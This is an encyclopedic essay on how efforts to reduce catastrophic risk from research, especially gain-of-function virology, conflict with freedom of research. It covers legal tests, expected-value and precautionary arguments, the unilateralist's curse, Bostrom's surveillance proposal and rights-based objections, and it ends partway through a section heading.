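# Catastrophic-risk reduction and individual rights such as freedom of research

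## Catastrophic risk, freedom of research and how they collide

Freedom of research is the freedom to choose questions and methods, carry out the work, draw conclusions and publish them. Human rights treaties and many national constitutions protect it. But a small part of science carries some risk of disaster on a very large scale. An altered virus might escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic, or a published method might help someone start one on purpose. People who prioritize preventing such disasters ask researchers not to do certain work and ask governments to stop anyone who does it anyway, which brings them into conflict with freedom of research. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) traces the worry back to the nuclear physicists of the early twentieth century. Today it centres on biology and artificial intelligence.

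### How large a disaster

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or gravely harms a large part of humanity. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most writers treat existential risks as the most extreme catastrophic risks, and they usually count an irreversible collapse as existential.

The field has not agreed on how large "a large part" must be. Sundaram and Mani found one widely used definition that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, another at a tenth of the world's population, and a third at a quarter of the population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people, about eighty times the death toll in the first definition. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed up to 100 million people.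 Even that highest estimate is 5.4% of the people then alive, which is well above the first threshold but below the second. The Black Death is one of the few events in history that may have met all three definitions.

The vagueness of the best-known definition of existential risk is a bigger problem for legislators than for philosophers. Voeneky (2015), in *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights*, points out that phrases such as "desirable development" in that definition are too loose to sort cases rationally, and the law has to treat like cases alike.

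### From the laboratory to the disaster

Research can lead to catastrophe by accident, through misuse, or through the knowledge it produces. For example, a technician might accidentally catch a modified virus and carry it home. The fear that a high-energy physics experiment might destroy the Earth also concerns an accident, since the experiment itself would do the damage. Misuse occurs when someone uses a strain, a machine or a technique in a harmful way. Soumya Swaminathan, then chief scientist of the World Health Organization (WHO), writes in the foreword to its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) that people can misuse science inadvertently as well as on purpose.

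Harmful knowledge overlaps with misuse but is harder to contain, because the person who does the harm never has to come near the laboratory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its usual name, "information hazard", which he defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Sometimes the danger lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It can also lie in the idea itself or in the proof that something is possible, in which case removing the sequence from a paper doesn't remove the danger. Even publicly available facts may become more dangerous when an expert points out which of them matter most. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire by revealing to an adversary that the secret is worth having. Bostrom catalogues these harms without weighing them against the benefits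 of open information, so his paper is not in itself an argument for censorship.

Which precaution is useful depends on how the research could cause harm. Sealed rooms and protective suits guard against accidental leaks, and cutting the method from a paper guards against its misuse by readers, but neither precaution helps with the other risk.

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but others could use its results to do serious harm. In a much-cited Australian example, scientists looking for a way to make rodents infertile added a gene to mousepox and produced a virus that killed even immunized mice. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) recounts the worry that the same modification might work on smallpox. Because almost any finding in biology has some harmful use, a US advisory board in 2007 defined a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", for work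 whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment.

Rappert reports that of the 74,000 biology manuscripts the Nature Publishing Group received between 2005 and 2008, editors identified 28 as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. This is weak evidence that the rest were harmless. Rappert attributes the low numbers partly to how reviewers look for danger and how they weigh it.

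### The parts of a researcher's freedom

A scientist doing an experiment chooses a question, obtains materials and money, carries out the work and usually publishes the results. A government can restrict one of these steps without restricting the others.

Article 15 of the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, the main international text on the subject, obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interpreted this freedom as covering at least independent judgement, the choice of aims and methods, and cooperation with colleagues at home and abroad. It added that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results. The comment does not bind states, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating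 in uncharted terrain*, and its influence depends on how legitimate its readers consider it.

The parts of freedom of research are not equally protected. In the committee's view, a state must meet a strict burden of justification for any limit on the content of research. States also have a duty to finance science, but the committee wants public funds to go first to areas of greatest need, such as health and food, and neither point entitles a particular scientist to a grant for a particular experiment. A government can therefore defend refusing to fund research more easily than banning it, although the two may have much the same effect on a laboratory that depends on public grants.

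A current example is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways, such as helping it spread or infect new species, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. If a virologist's project to make a bird flu virus spread between mammals through the air met that definition, it could not receive federal money.

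The policy prohibits the project if a federal grant funds it. If a private donor funds it at an institution that takes no federal money, the policy does not forbid it, but "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight and warns that institutions without such oversight may find it harder to get federal money later. The prohibition also does not cover work in which the virologist only designs the virus on a computer, unless that work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy applies again if the virologist proposes to build the virus. Journals "could consider" a stricter review than usual before publishing the work.

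Leaving out privately funded research limits the intrusion on freedom but creates a safety gap, because a virus made with private money spreads as well as any other. The US Government acknowledges this gap and notes that stopping such work everywhere in the country would take new legislation.

### What makes a right different

Some legal rights are absolute, so a state may never override them. The standard example is the right not to be tortured. A government may not torture a scientist to find out where a stolen virus is, even if millions of lives depend on the answer. Most rights are qualified, meaning a state may limit them if it meets stated conditions. Freedom of research is a qualified right, and the committee writes that it "is not absolute".

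The conditions usually take the form of a proportionality test. A court asks whether the limit has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, works, is the least restrictive effective means and does more good than harm. A ban on an experiment fails the test if a better-sealed laboratory would make the experiment just as safe, however real the danger. The state has to justify the restriction, so scientists do not have to prove that their work should be allowed.

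The duty to respect a right requires a government not to violate it, and the duty to protect requires the government to act when something else threatens the right. Lawyers call the second kind a positive obligation. Voeneky observes that states owe both duties where life and health are concerned, which creates a legal conflict over dangerous research. In a decision about a single experiment, a government must respect the virologist's freedom and also protect the lives of everyone the virus could reach. Voeneky leaves open the hard question of whether the duty to protect extends to a danger that is improbable and that nobody can quantify.

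The committee also wants states to protect researchers by ensuring that private investors do not use their money to restrict scientific freedom. It considers the public's right to take part in controlling the risks of science to be part of the same right that protects scientists.

The debate needs law as well as moral argument because a moral claim may be correct and still bind nobody. A constitutional or treaty right binds the state that accepted it, even if that state believes it has the better moral argument, and a court can often enforce it. In 2015, Voeneky saw hardly any legal reasoning in the debate about existential risk and feared that cost-benefit calculation would become the main basis for new rules by default. The concern is fair, because someone who only adds up expected losses may conclude that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction outweighs any amount of curiosity. If a government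 bound by a treaty reaches the same conclusion, it has established only its aim and must still defend the means it uses to pursue it.

Human rights primarily bind states. If a group of scientists decides to drop a line of work, or a private journal declines a paper, no state has interfered. This changes once officials pressure the group or the journal.

### Restrictions from mild to severe

With most dangerous activities, society can let people go ahead and make them pay for any damage. This fails for the most extreme risks because, as Sundaram (2023) remarks in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Restrictions meant to prevent catastrophe must therefore apply before any harm occurs, and often before anyone knows whether it would. They can be roughly ranked by how strict they are.

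| Restriction | What it involves | Part of the freedom it touches | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The researcher tells a funder, institution or journal about possible dangers | None directly; it adds work | From 2020 a large AI conference required authors to describe the wider impact of their papers, as Sundaram reports |
| Risk assessment | The researcher and the institution weigh harms and benefits in writing | The experiment, through delay | The US Government requires it for federally funded work that might prove to be dangerous gain-of-function research |
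| Prior review | An outside panel examines the plan before the work begins | The experiment | A single federal panel in the same US policy, with a target of 90 days |
| Funding conditions | The funder refuses money or attaches terms | Money | The US bar on federal funds |
| Licence | The work is unlawful without a permit | Materials and the experiment | Denmark licenses projects with direct weapons potential, according to Rappert |
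| Limits on publication | Someone holds back a paper or cuts details from it | Publishing | A US advisory board's request for cuts in two bird flu papers, which Rappert describes |
| Moratorium | A temporary halt, voluntary or imposed | The experiment, for a time | Forty flu researchers began a year-long pause in the same dispute |
| Permanent ban | The law closes a line of work with no end date | The choice of question and all that follows | The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention forbids developing such weapons, as Sundaram and Mani note |
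| Surveillance of researchers | The authorities watch scientists in order to catch forbidden work | Every part, and private life as well | Bostrom's 2019 proposal, which Sundaram discusses |

The order is only approximate. A licence that officials never grant amounts to a ban, and a voluntary moratorium, like the one geneticists observed before their 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, may halt more work than a law would without infringing anyone's rights. Mild measures can also be strict. Under the US Government's policy, applicants for federal money must state in writing whether their work could fall under the definition, and the review panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a funded experiment unexpectedly becomes research that the policy forbids, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failure to recognize and report it can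 lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. Mild measures can also be applied inconsistently. There is still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), so two institutions can reach different conclusions about the same project.

How strictly the law restricts a dangerous technology can change from decade to decade. In 2003 the US National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved a security review, including those that make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more contagious. Six of the seven reappear, in slightly different words, in the 2026 definition, and they are now grounds for withholding federal funding altogether if the consequences could be serious enough.

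Bostrom's argument is at the top of the ladder. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn and supposes that one will eventually be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He sees few ways out, including much stronger policing and global government, though he allows that these may not be desirable all things considered. Sundaram objects that this way of thinking offers a choice between leaving scientists alone and policing them, and misses the training, professional norms and field culture that steer research most of the time. Those influences fall below the first rung, and a court would rarely have reason to examine them. They also depend on voluntary cooperation, which is a serious weakness if one determined group is enough to cause the disaster.

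Risk-focused ethics is any moral view that makes reducing the chance of catastrophe a leading duty of researchers and states. It often appeals to the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. On such a view, a large enough possible loss is always a reason for stricter restrictions, and if the possible loss is human extinction, it is hard to say where that reason stops applying. A human rights lawyer starts from the least restrictive measure and wants a separate justification for each stricter one. Voeneky, who built a research project on risk ethics and human rights law, would keep out of international law any principle of risk ethics that is incompatible with human rights law. This leaves open how much of risk-focused ethics would remain, and whether it can guide the law without violating rights.

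## The moral case for restricting dangerous research

### Counting expected deaths

The simplest argument for restricting a dangerous experiment is based on its expected death toll, which is the chance of disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose an experiment has a one in ten million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Its expected death toll is 800. In all likelihood nobody would die, but someone who goes strictly by expected values would consider the experiment as bad as a study that was certain to kill 800 people, which no ethics committee would approve.

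The 800 deaths include only people now alive. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that most of the loss would be the lives that never begin. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone would end a history that might otherwise run for another billion years.

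Bostrom estimates that if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length are possible. An experiment with a one in ten million chance of preventing all of them has an expected loss of a billion lives, compared with 800 if only people alive today are counted. If future minds could run on computers, his estimate rises to 10⁵² lives.

The choice between these totals can determine whether an experiment should go ahead. If the experiment would also lead to a vaccine that saves 10,000 people, someone who counts only the living should allow it, since 10,000 lives saved outweigh 800 expected deaths, but someone who gives future generations equal weight should stop it. That person should allow it too if the vaccine would itself cut the risk of human extinction by more than one in ten million, and defenders of an experiment can often make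 some case that it would.

Bostrom reaches his totals by assuming that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, even if present choices determine whether it ever begins. He describes this as a simplified version of one class of moral theories and does not try to settle which theory is right. The figure of 800 requires only the first assumption.

A reassuring safety report may be wrong, so it reduces the expected loss by less than its stated figure implies. Suppose, for illustration, that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a crucial mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, so the quality of the analysis matters more than its result. Bostrom makes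 the general point that when a calculated risk is very small, the chance of a flaw in the calculation can easily be larger.

From this he derives a rule he calls "maxipok": maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He endorses it only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he grants that there "clearly are moral ends other than the prevention of existential catastrophe". The rule is advice about where altruists should put their effort. Justifying a ban on research would also require showing that the ban lowers the risk and that researchers have no right that rules it out. Some critics also doubt that such tiny probabilities should carry so much weight.

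Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes counts against sweeping bans on research. It includes permanent stagnation as well as extinction, and one of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A world government that permanently stopped all risky science might therefore cause an existential catastrophe while trying to prevent one.

### Planning for the worst case

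The calculation requires a probability, and there may be no reliable one for a new kind of virus or machine. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, made the best-known attempt to do without one in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). His starting point appears in an earlier essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, which discusses a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus describes people who plough the earth and net the sea without doing lasting harm to either. Human power then seemed too slight to upset nature's balance, so older ethics had little reason to consider the long-term survival of nature or humanity. Jonas thought modern technology had changed that.

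In the book, Jonas concludes that people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the continued existence of genuinely human life. They may gamble with their own lives, but not with the existence of humanity. Where a technology could threaten humanity's existence, he wants decision-makers to give the pessimistic forecast more weight than the optimistic one. He calls his method a "heuristics of fear", meaning that people discover what they value by imagining its loss. Philosophers generally credit the book with laying the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle.

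In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer wrote that full freedom of inquiry was easy to champion when "knowledge was scant and technology feeble", and asked whether scientific inquiry should still be exempt from question. He called such a challenge from a scientist "akin to heresy".

Jonas's approach is hard to check against experience. If people heed a warning and the disaster never comes, the warning looks foolish. Jonas anticipated this, and *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his reply: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He therefore thought it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. He is right about successful warnings, but anyone whose warning was mistaken can offer the same defence. Jonas also suggested that an ecological crisis might make tyranny necessary, and critics have accused him of authoritarianism.

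In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which covers only cost-effective measures. In *Laws of Fear*, he argues that the broader principle is incoherent because precautions create dangers of their own. A ban on a virus experiment removes the danger of a leak, but it may also leave doctors without a treatment that the experiment would have made possible.

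Sunstein's exception is the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2005) applies when people face catastrophic risks and cannot assign probabilities to them. Regulators might then do best to follow "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) adds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Because expected value depends on probabilities, his case for precaution doesn't rest only on ignorance of them.

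Economists speak of "Knightian uncertainty" when people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning them probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, examines when it is then reasonable to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. In an example he takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds has good reason to take B. Gardiner borrows three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains he gives up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

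A proposal in virology might meet these conditions. Suppose a laboratory could learn nearly as much from a weakened strain as from one that spreads between people. Using the dangerous strain would add little knowledge and could at worst cause a pandemic, so a regulator can refuse permission without knowing how likely a pandemic is. But if only the dangerous strain could show how to make a vaccine, refusing would mean giving up a great deal, and the regulator would need some idea of the odds.

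Without the requirement that the threat be realistic, maximin would forbid almost all research, because someone with enough imagination can construct a path from almost any experiment to the end of the world. But this requirement makes the rule depend on probabilities. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged how likely it is. Maximin also gives no answer when both options have the same worst case. For example, allowing a line of research might risk an artificial plague that kills everyone, while banning it might leave humanity defenceless against a natural plague that does the same.

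Maximin can also require large sacrifices. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. Under maximin, it might spend so much on one potential catastrophe that it has nothing left for the hazards that will almost certainly strike. He makes a similar point about artificial intelligence, where eliminating the worst case would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also observes that earlier writers' examples of where maximin should apply, such as genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look "badly out of date". That should worry anyone who relies on maximin, because they have to recognize an unacceptable danger before they have much evidence about it.

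Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare, since regulators can often put a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other and the safer option does not give up very much. He defends no simple rule for the hardest cases, but he considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, even if some of those measures turn out to be unnecessary.

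### When one laboratory is enough

Even if every scientist is careful and means well, dangerous research may go ahead far more often than it should, because it takes only one laboratory to do it. Suppose 20 laboratories could each run an experiment that is too dangerous, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%.

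*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) remarks that everyone else at the auction thinks the winner has paid too much.

In a model by Bostrom and his co-authors, N people each estimate a project's value, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the errors are normally distributed and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, that chance is about half with only four people. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, because the most optimistic person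 decides for everyone and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

The formula holds only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't, because scientists read many of the same papers and learn similar habits. If all 20 laboratories had exactly the same blind spot, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that any of them went ahead would be 5% instead of 64%. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between. The model also assumes that every laboratory can act and that one action is enough to do the harm. These assumptions fit publication well, because nobody can reliably withdraw a method once it is public. They fit an experiment less well if only two facilities in the world could carry it out.

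Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". People acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, enough that the group would no longer be biased towards acting if everyone did the same. One way to comply is to share data and reasoning before deciding, although this doesn't help if the data themselves are dangerous. Another is for each person to ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, the apparent benefit needed to justify acting rises from 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two people to 1 with four.

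The remaining way is to "comply in action, defy in thought". A scientist can keep believing that the experiment is safe but defer to a law, a majority vote or the likely result if a vote were held. Even letting the tallest person decide would do fairly well in the model, because a single decision-maker is as likely to err in one direction as the other.

It is less clear who should vote. Scientists who thought a line of work too dangerous may never have learned how to do it, so a vote among those who can do it may exclude some of the people most likely to object. Millions of people whom the project would affect might also have a claim to be heard. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open. They also warn that deferring to national law may only move the problem from scientists to countries, because the country that views the project most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

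The same calculation applies when many people hold a veto. If any of 20 independent reviewers can block a project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe and useful project dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is 64%. Bostrom and colleagues count this kind of blocking as part of the curse and cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. Their principle therefore supports collective decisions, which are not always cautious.

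Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a historical objection, that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept silent if he had imagined a vote among the officials with access to them. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* sides with the mavericks and notes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggest that scholars in the past may have deferred so much to authority that a bias towards acting alone did some good, whereas science now rewards originality. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and they claim only a prima facie case for conformity.

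### What follows for researchers and for states

A scientist who accepts these arguments should assess the possible harm before starting, including harm from other people's use of the results. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to also consult others, especially people who decided against similar work. But consultation can create an information hazard. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and each explanation spreads the secret.

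The next step is to withhold a result or method that readers could use to do harm. Bostrom considers censorship "at best a stopgap measure", since other scientists may rediscover what the first one concealed. He also thinks people should not do some work at all, such as developing bioweapons or using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply. He asks them to think twice before speeding up tools such as DNA synthesis machines, which could make dangerous work easier. In general, he favours slowing down dangerous technologies and accelerating protective ones, so that the defence arrives before the threat. On this view, a delay can be worthwhile even if someone will eventually make the invention.

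States can impose precautions on scientists who would not take them voluntarily. Richard Posner, a US judge and legal scholar, proposed in *Catastrophe* (2004) that a federal board review projects in specified fields, including experiments in particle accelerators, and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Such a board would remove the unilateralist's curse within one country, because laboratories would no longer decide separately. It would have no power over laboratories abroad, and its members could make mistakes.

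Licensing is a more selective approach. Bostrom suggests that licences could discourage amateur genetic engineering, that some laboratories could run background checks on their staff, and that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to order so that fewer people would own synthesis machines. He also suggests that funders and ethics committees consider whether a project's findings might help bioterrorists. These measures would leave most biological research unrestricted, but he expects them to protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

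Bostrom's story about Szilard also shows how badly a broad ban could fail. If the US government had banned nuclear physics to protect the secret, universities would have had to close their physics departments without a full explanation. Expelled students would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. Physicists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Bostrom dismisses a general halt to research as unworkable, though he thinks limited restrictions can make sense.

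### Watching everyone

If dangerous knowledge gets out sooner or later, restricting research only buys time, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis leads to much more drastic measures. The hypothesis is that the urn of inventions contains a black ball, a technology that makes devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

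If anyone could cause mass destruction with common materials such as batteries and glass, the authorities could not confiscate all the materials, and the threat of punishment might not deter everyone. Bostrom concludes that states would need to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack, and that global governance would have to ensure that every state did so. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global output.

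Bostrom writes that preventive policing and global governance together could make it safe to continue scientific and technological development. This proposal would restrict research less than many milder ones, because scientists would keep much of their freedom to choose questions and methods, but everyone would lose their privacy. Bostrom adds that if a single malicious act could cause a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused the monitoring this requires because of a constitutional right to privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

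Bostrom derives all this by assuming that the hypothesis is true, but he endorses much less. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks any confidence that it is false would be unreasonable. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow political alternatives. He writes that the paper "offers no judgment" on the overall balance, and he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

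He does maintain that the hypothesis gives governments some reason to build these powers, and that it may be too late if they wait for a clear threat. A surveillance system takes years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. This makes his disclaimer less reassuring, because anyone who accepts the point about timing can never cite the absence of a visible threat as a reason not to start building.

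In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the University of Colorado philosopher Michael Huemer reaches a similar conclusion from a libertarian starting point. He calculates that if humanity lasts another million years at roughly its present size, about 100 trillion more people will live, so a one in a million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. He also argues that technology keeps becoming more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can nearly always turn it to bad ends. In his view, if this continues for long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything, and at least one of 8 billion people will want to.

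Huemer considers three responses. Governments could control only the most dangerous technologies, which has worked so far with nuclear weapons, but they may not foresee every threat. They could build defences, but destruction is usually easier than protection. That leaves constant monitoring of everyone, including government officials. He also lists a fourth option, "a better alternative", which he leaves blank and asks readers to fill in.

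The weakest step is the extrapolation, which assumes that individuals will gain the power to destroy humanity before defences improve enough or people settle on other planets. When a reader suggested that civilization might spread across planets first, Huemer answered that world-destroying technology looks much closer. Another reader objected that the state is itself an existential risk, having ruined whole peoples in the past. Huemer agreed, but said that this does not solve the problem of dangerous individuals. He doesn't discuss slowing the research that would produce such technologies, an obvious alternative that would restrict some laboratories instead of watching 8 billion people.

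Huemer presents an argument for "a pretty intrusive state", not for tyranny in the ordinary sense, and hopes that someone can refute it. He says he chose the title to attract clicks and that there is no interesting argument for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government. His later writing suggests that he has not accepted the argument's conclusion. In July 2026, on the blog where he and Fileva publish, he posted essays on how a society could maintain law and order and defend itself without any government.

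## The moral case for rights as limits on risk reduction

### Why scientists should be free

Someone who decides by adding up expected deaths treats a scientist's freedom as one benefit among many, and would restrict it whenever that prevented enough expected deaths. People who believe in rights think it can be wrong to stop the scientist even if doing so would produce somewhat better results overall. They have to explain why research deserves this protection and how far the protection extends when the research endangers others.

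The classic source is *On Liberty* (1859) by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who gave four reasons for letting people express unpopular opinions. The opinion may be true, because people who feel certain are often mistaken. Even a false opinion may contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. People who never hear a belief challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and may eventually forget what it means.

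Mill's point that authorities can be mistaken is the most useful one for a scientist defending an experiment that officials want to stop. The officials may be wrong about the danger, and more research may be the only way to find out. But the argument suits opinions better than experiments, because nobody can recall a virus that has escaped the laboratory the way critics can answer a mistaken opinion after it is published.

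Another argument is that nobody can predict what research will discover. Vannevar Bush, who directed US military research during the Second World War, made the case for autonomous science in his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. If a cure can come from any field, a government that closes one field may prevent cures without knowing it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of work by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, compares this argument to business executives' claim that unregulated profit is the only sure solution to poverty. Unpredictability is also a reason to fear research. The Australian scientists who made mousepox deadlier were trying to make rodents infertile.

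Freedom of research also matters to scientists themselves, whatever they discover. Many build their lives around a question, and Mill thought that real freedom meant "pursuing our own good in our own way". Aikin and Talisse point out that research programmes need people and money committed years in advance. Scientists could hardly make such commitments if they had to stop whenever someone revised their estimate of the consequences. Mill added, however, that people must not deprive others of the same freedom, and an experiment that kills someone takes away all of that person's freedom.

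### Kitcher's case against an unconditional right

In *Constraints on Free Inquiry*, a chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher denies that Mill's arguments give scientists an unconditional right to inquire. Mill had in mind opinions about how to live, such as religious beliefs, and valued debate because it helps people choose their own goals. Kitcher argues that some research makes it harder for people who already have the fewest options to choose theirs.

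Kitcher's examples are studies of innate differences between races or sexes. Suppose scientists ask whether members of a disadvantaged group are naturally less suited to some profession, and the evidence is so unclear that a careful reader would put the probability at about 50%. Because of old prejudices, most of the public will treat it as near proof of the difference, and the group will lose respect and public support. If the evidence favoured equality, few people would change their minds, so the group would gain little. The group can therefore expect harm from the research and almost no benefit, and he concludes that scientists ought not to do it.

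Kitcher considers the objection that this reasoning would have justified silencing Galileo. He answers that Galileo and Darwin challenged beliefs that almost everyone held, whereas these studies support what many people already privately believe. In response to the fear that one exception will lead to many, he suggests giving free inquiry the benefit of the doubt and abandoning a line of work only when the harm is clear. He also thinks society must fairly share the burdens of respecting rights. Where free inquiry would unfairly add to the burdens of disadvantaged people, he writes, "there can be no right to free inquiry".

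Kitcher nevertheless opposes a legal ban, because people would suspect the authorities of hiding an unpleasant truth, and that suspicion would strengthen the prejudice. He doubts that withdrawing public money would work any better. He also has little hope for self-restraint, because the scientists drawn to these subjects will find reasons to think his argument does not apply to them.

Only part of Kitcher's argument applies to catastrophic risk. A ban on studying a virus does not make the virus more contagious, so his main reason for opposing bans is much weaker in virology. Giving research the benefit of the doubt is also harder to defend there, because it may be too late to act once the harm is clear. His pessimism about self-restraint applies more strongly, since one overconfident laboratory could cause a pandemic. *Two Millian Arguments* proposes to meet Kitcher's concerns without restricting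 inquiry, through the open critical dialogue that the philosopher Helen Longino recommends. Such dialogue might correct a biased reading of evidence about ability, but it would not contain a virus that had escaped from a laboratory.

### How much risk violates a right

A dangerous experiment also involves the rights of everyone it could harm. If it is wrong to kill people, is it also wrong to give them a small chance of dying?

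A hypothetical experiment has a one in ten million chance of releasing a virus that kills everyone on Earth. If all goes well, it leads to a vaccine that spares every living person one day in bed with a mild illness. The risk shortens the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left to live by about two minutes. Although most people would probably accept losing two minutes in exchange for a day of health, nobody has asked for their consent.

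If people have a right not to be exposed to any risk at all, the experiment violates that right for 8 billion people, but almost everything else people do violates it too. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that such a right would forbid driving a car through a town and would make human society impossible.

Counting only actual harm leads to the opposite problem. The laboratory would then violate nobody's rights as long as the virus happened to stay inside, however careless the staff were. Hansson describes an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, anyone who judges acts by their actual results must say that she did the right thing. Hansson uses the example against a version of utilitarianism, but it applies equally here. Such a rule also gives a regulator no guidance before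 the experiment, the only time it would help.

A natural compromise is that a risk violates rights only above a certain probability. According to Hansson, the most commonly proposed thresholds for concern about a risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The imagined experiment is ten times safer than the stricter threshold, so it would pass. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that traditional rights have no such lower limit. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though the loss is trivial, so it is hard to see why a trivial probability should be exempt. Hansson concludes that any limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights. Steigleder is more optimistic in *Risk and Rights* and thinks a rights-based ethics can determine which risks are acceptable.

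These limits have another weakness in the case of catastrophes, because they apply to each person's chance of death, which is the same whether people would die separately or all at once.

### Compensation and fair exchange

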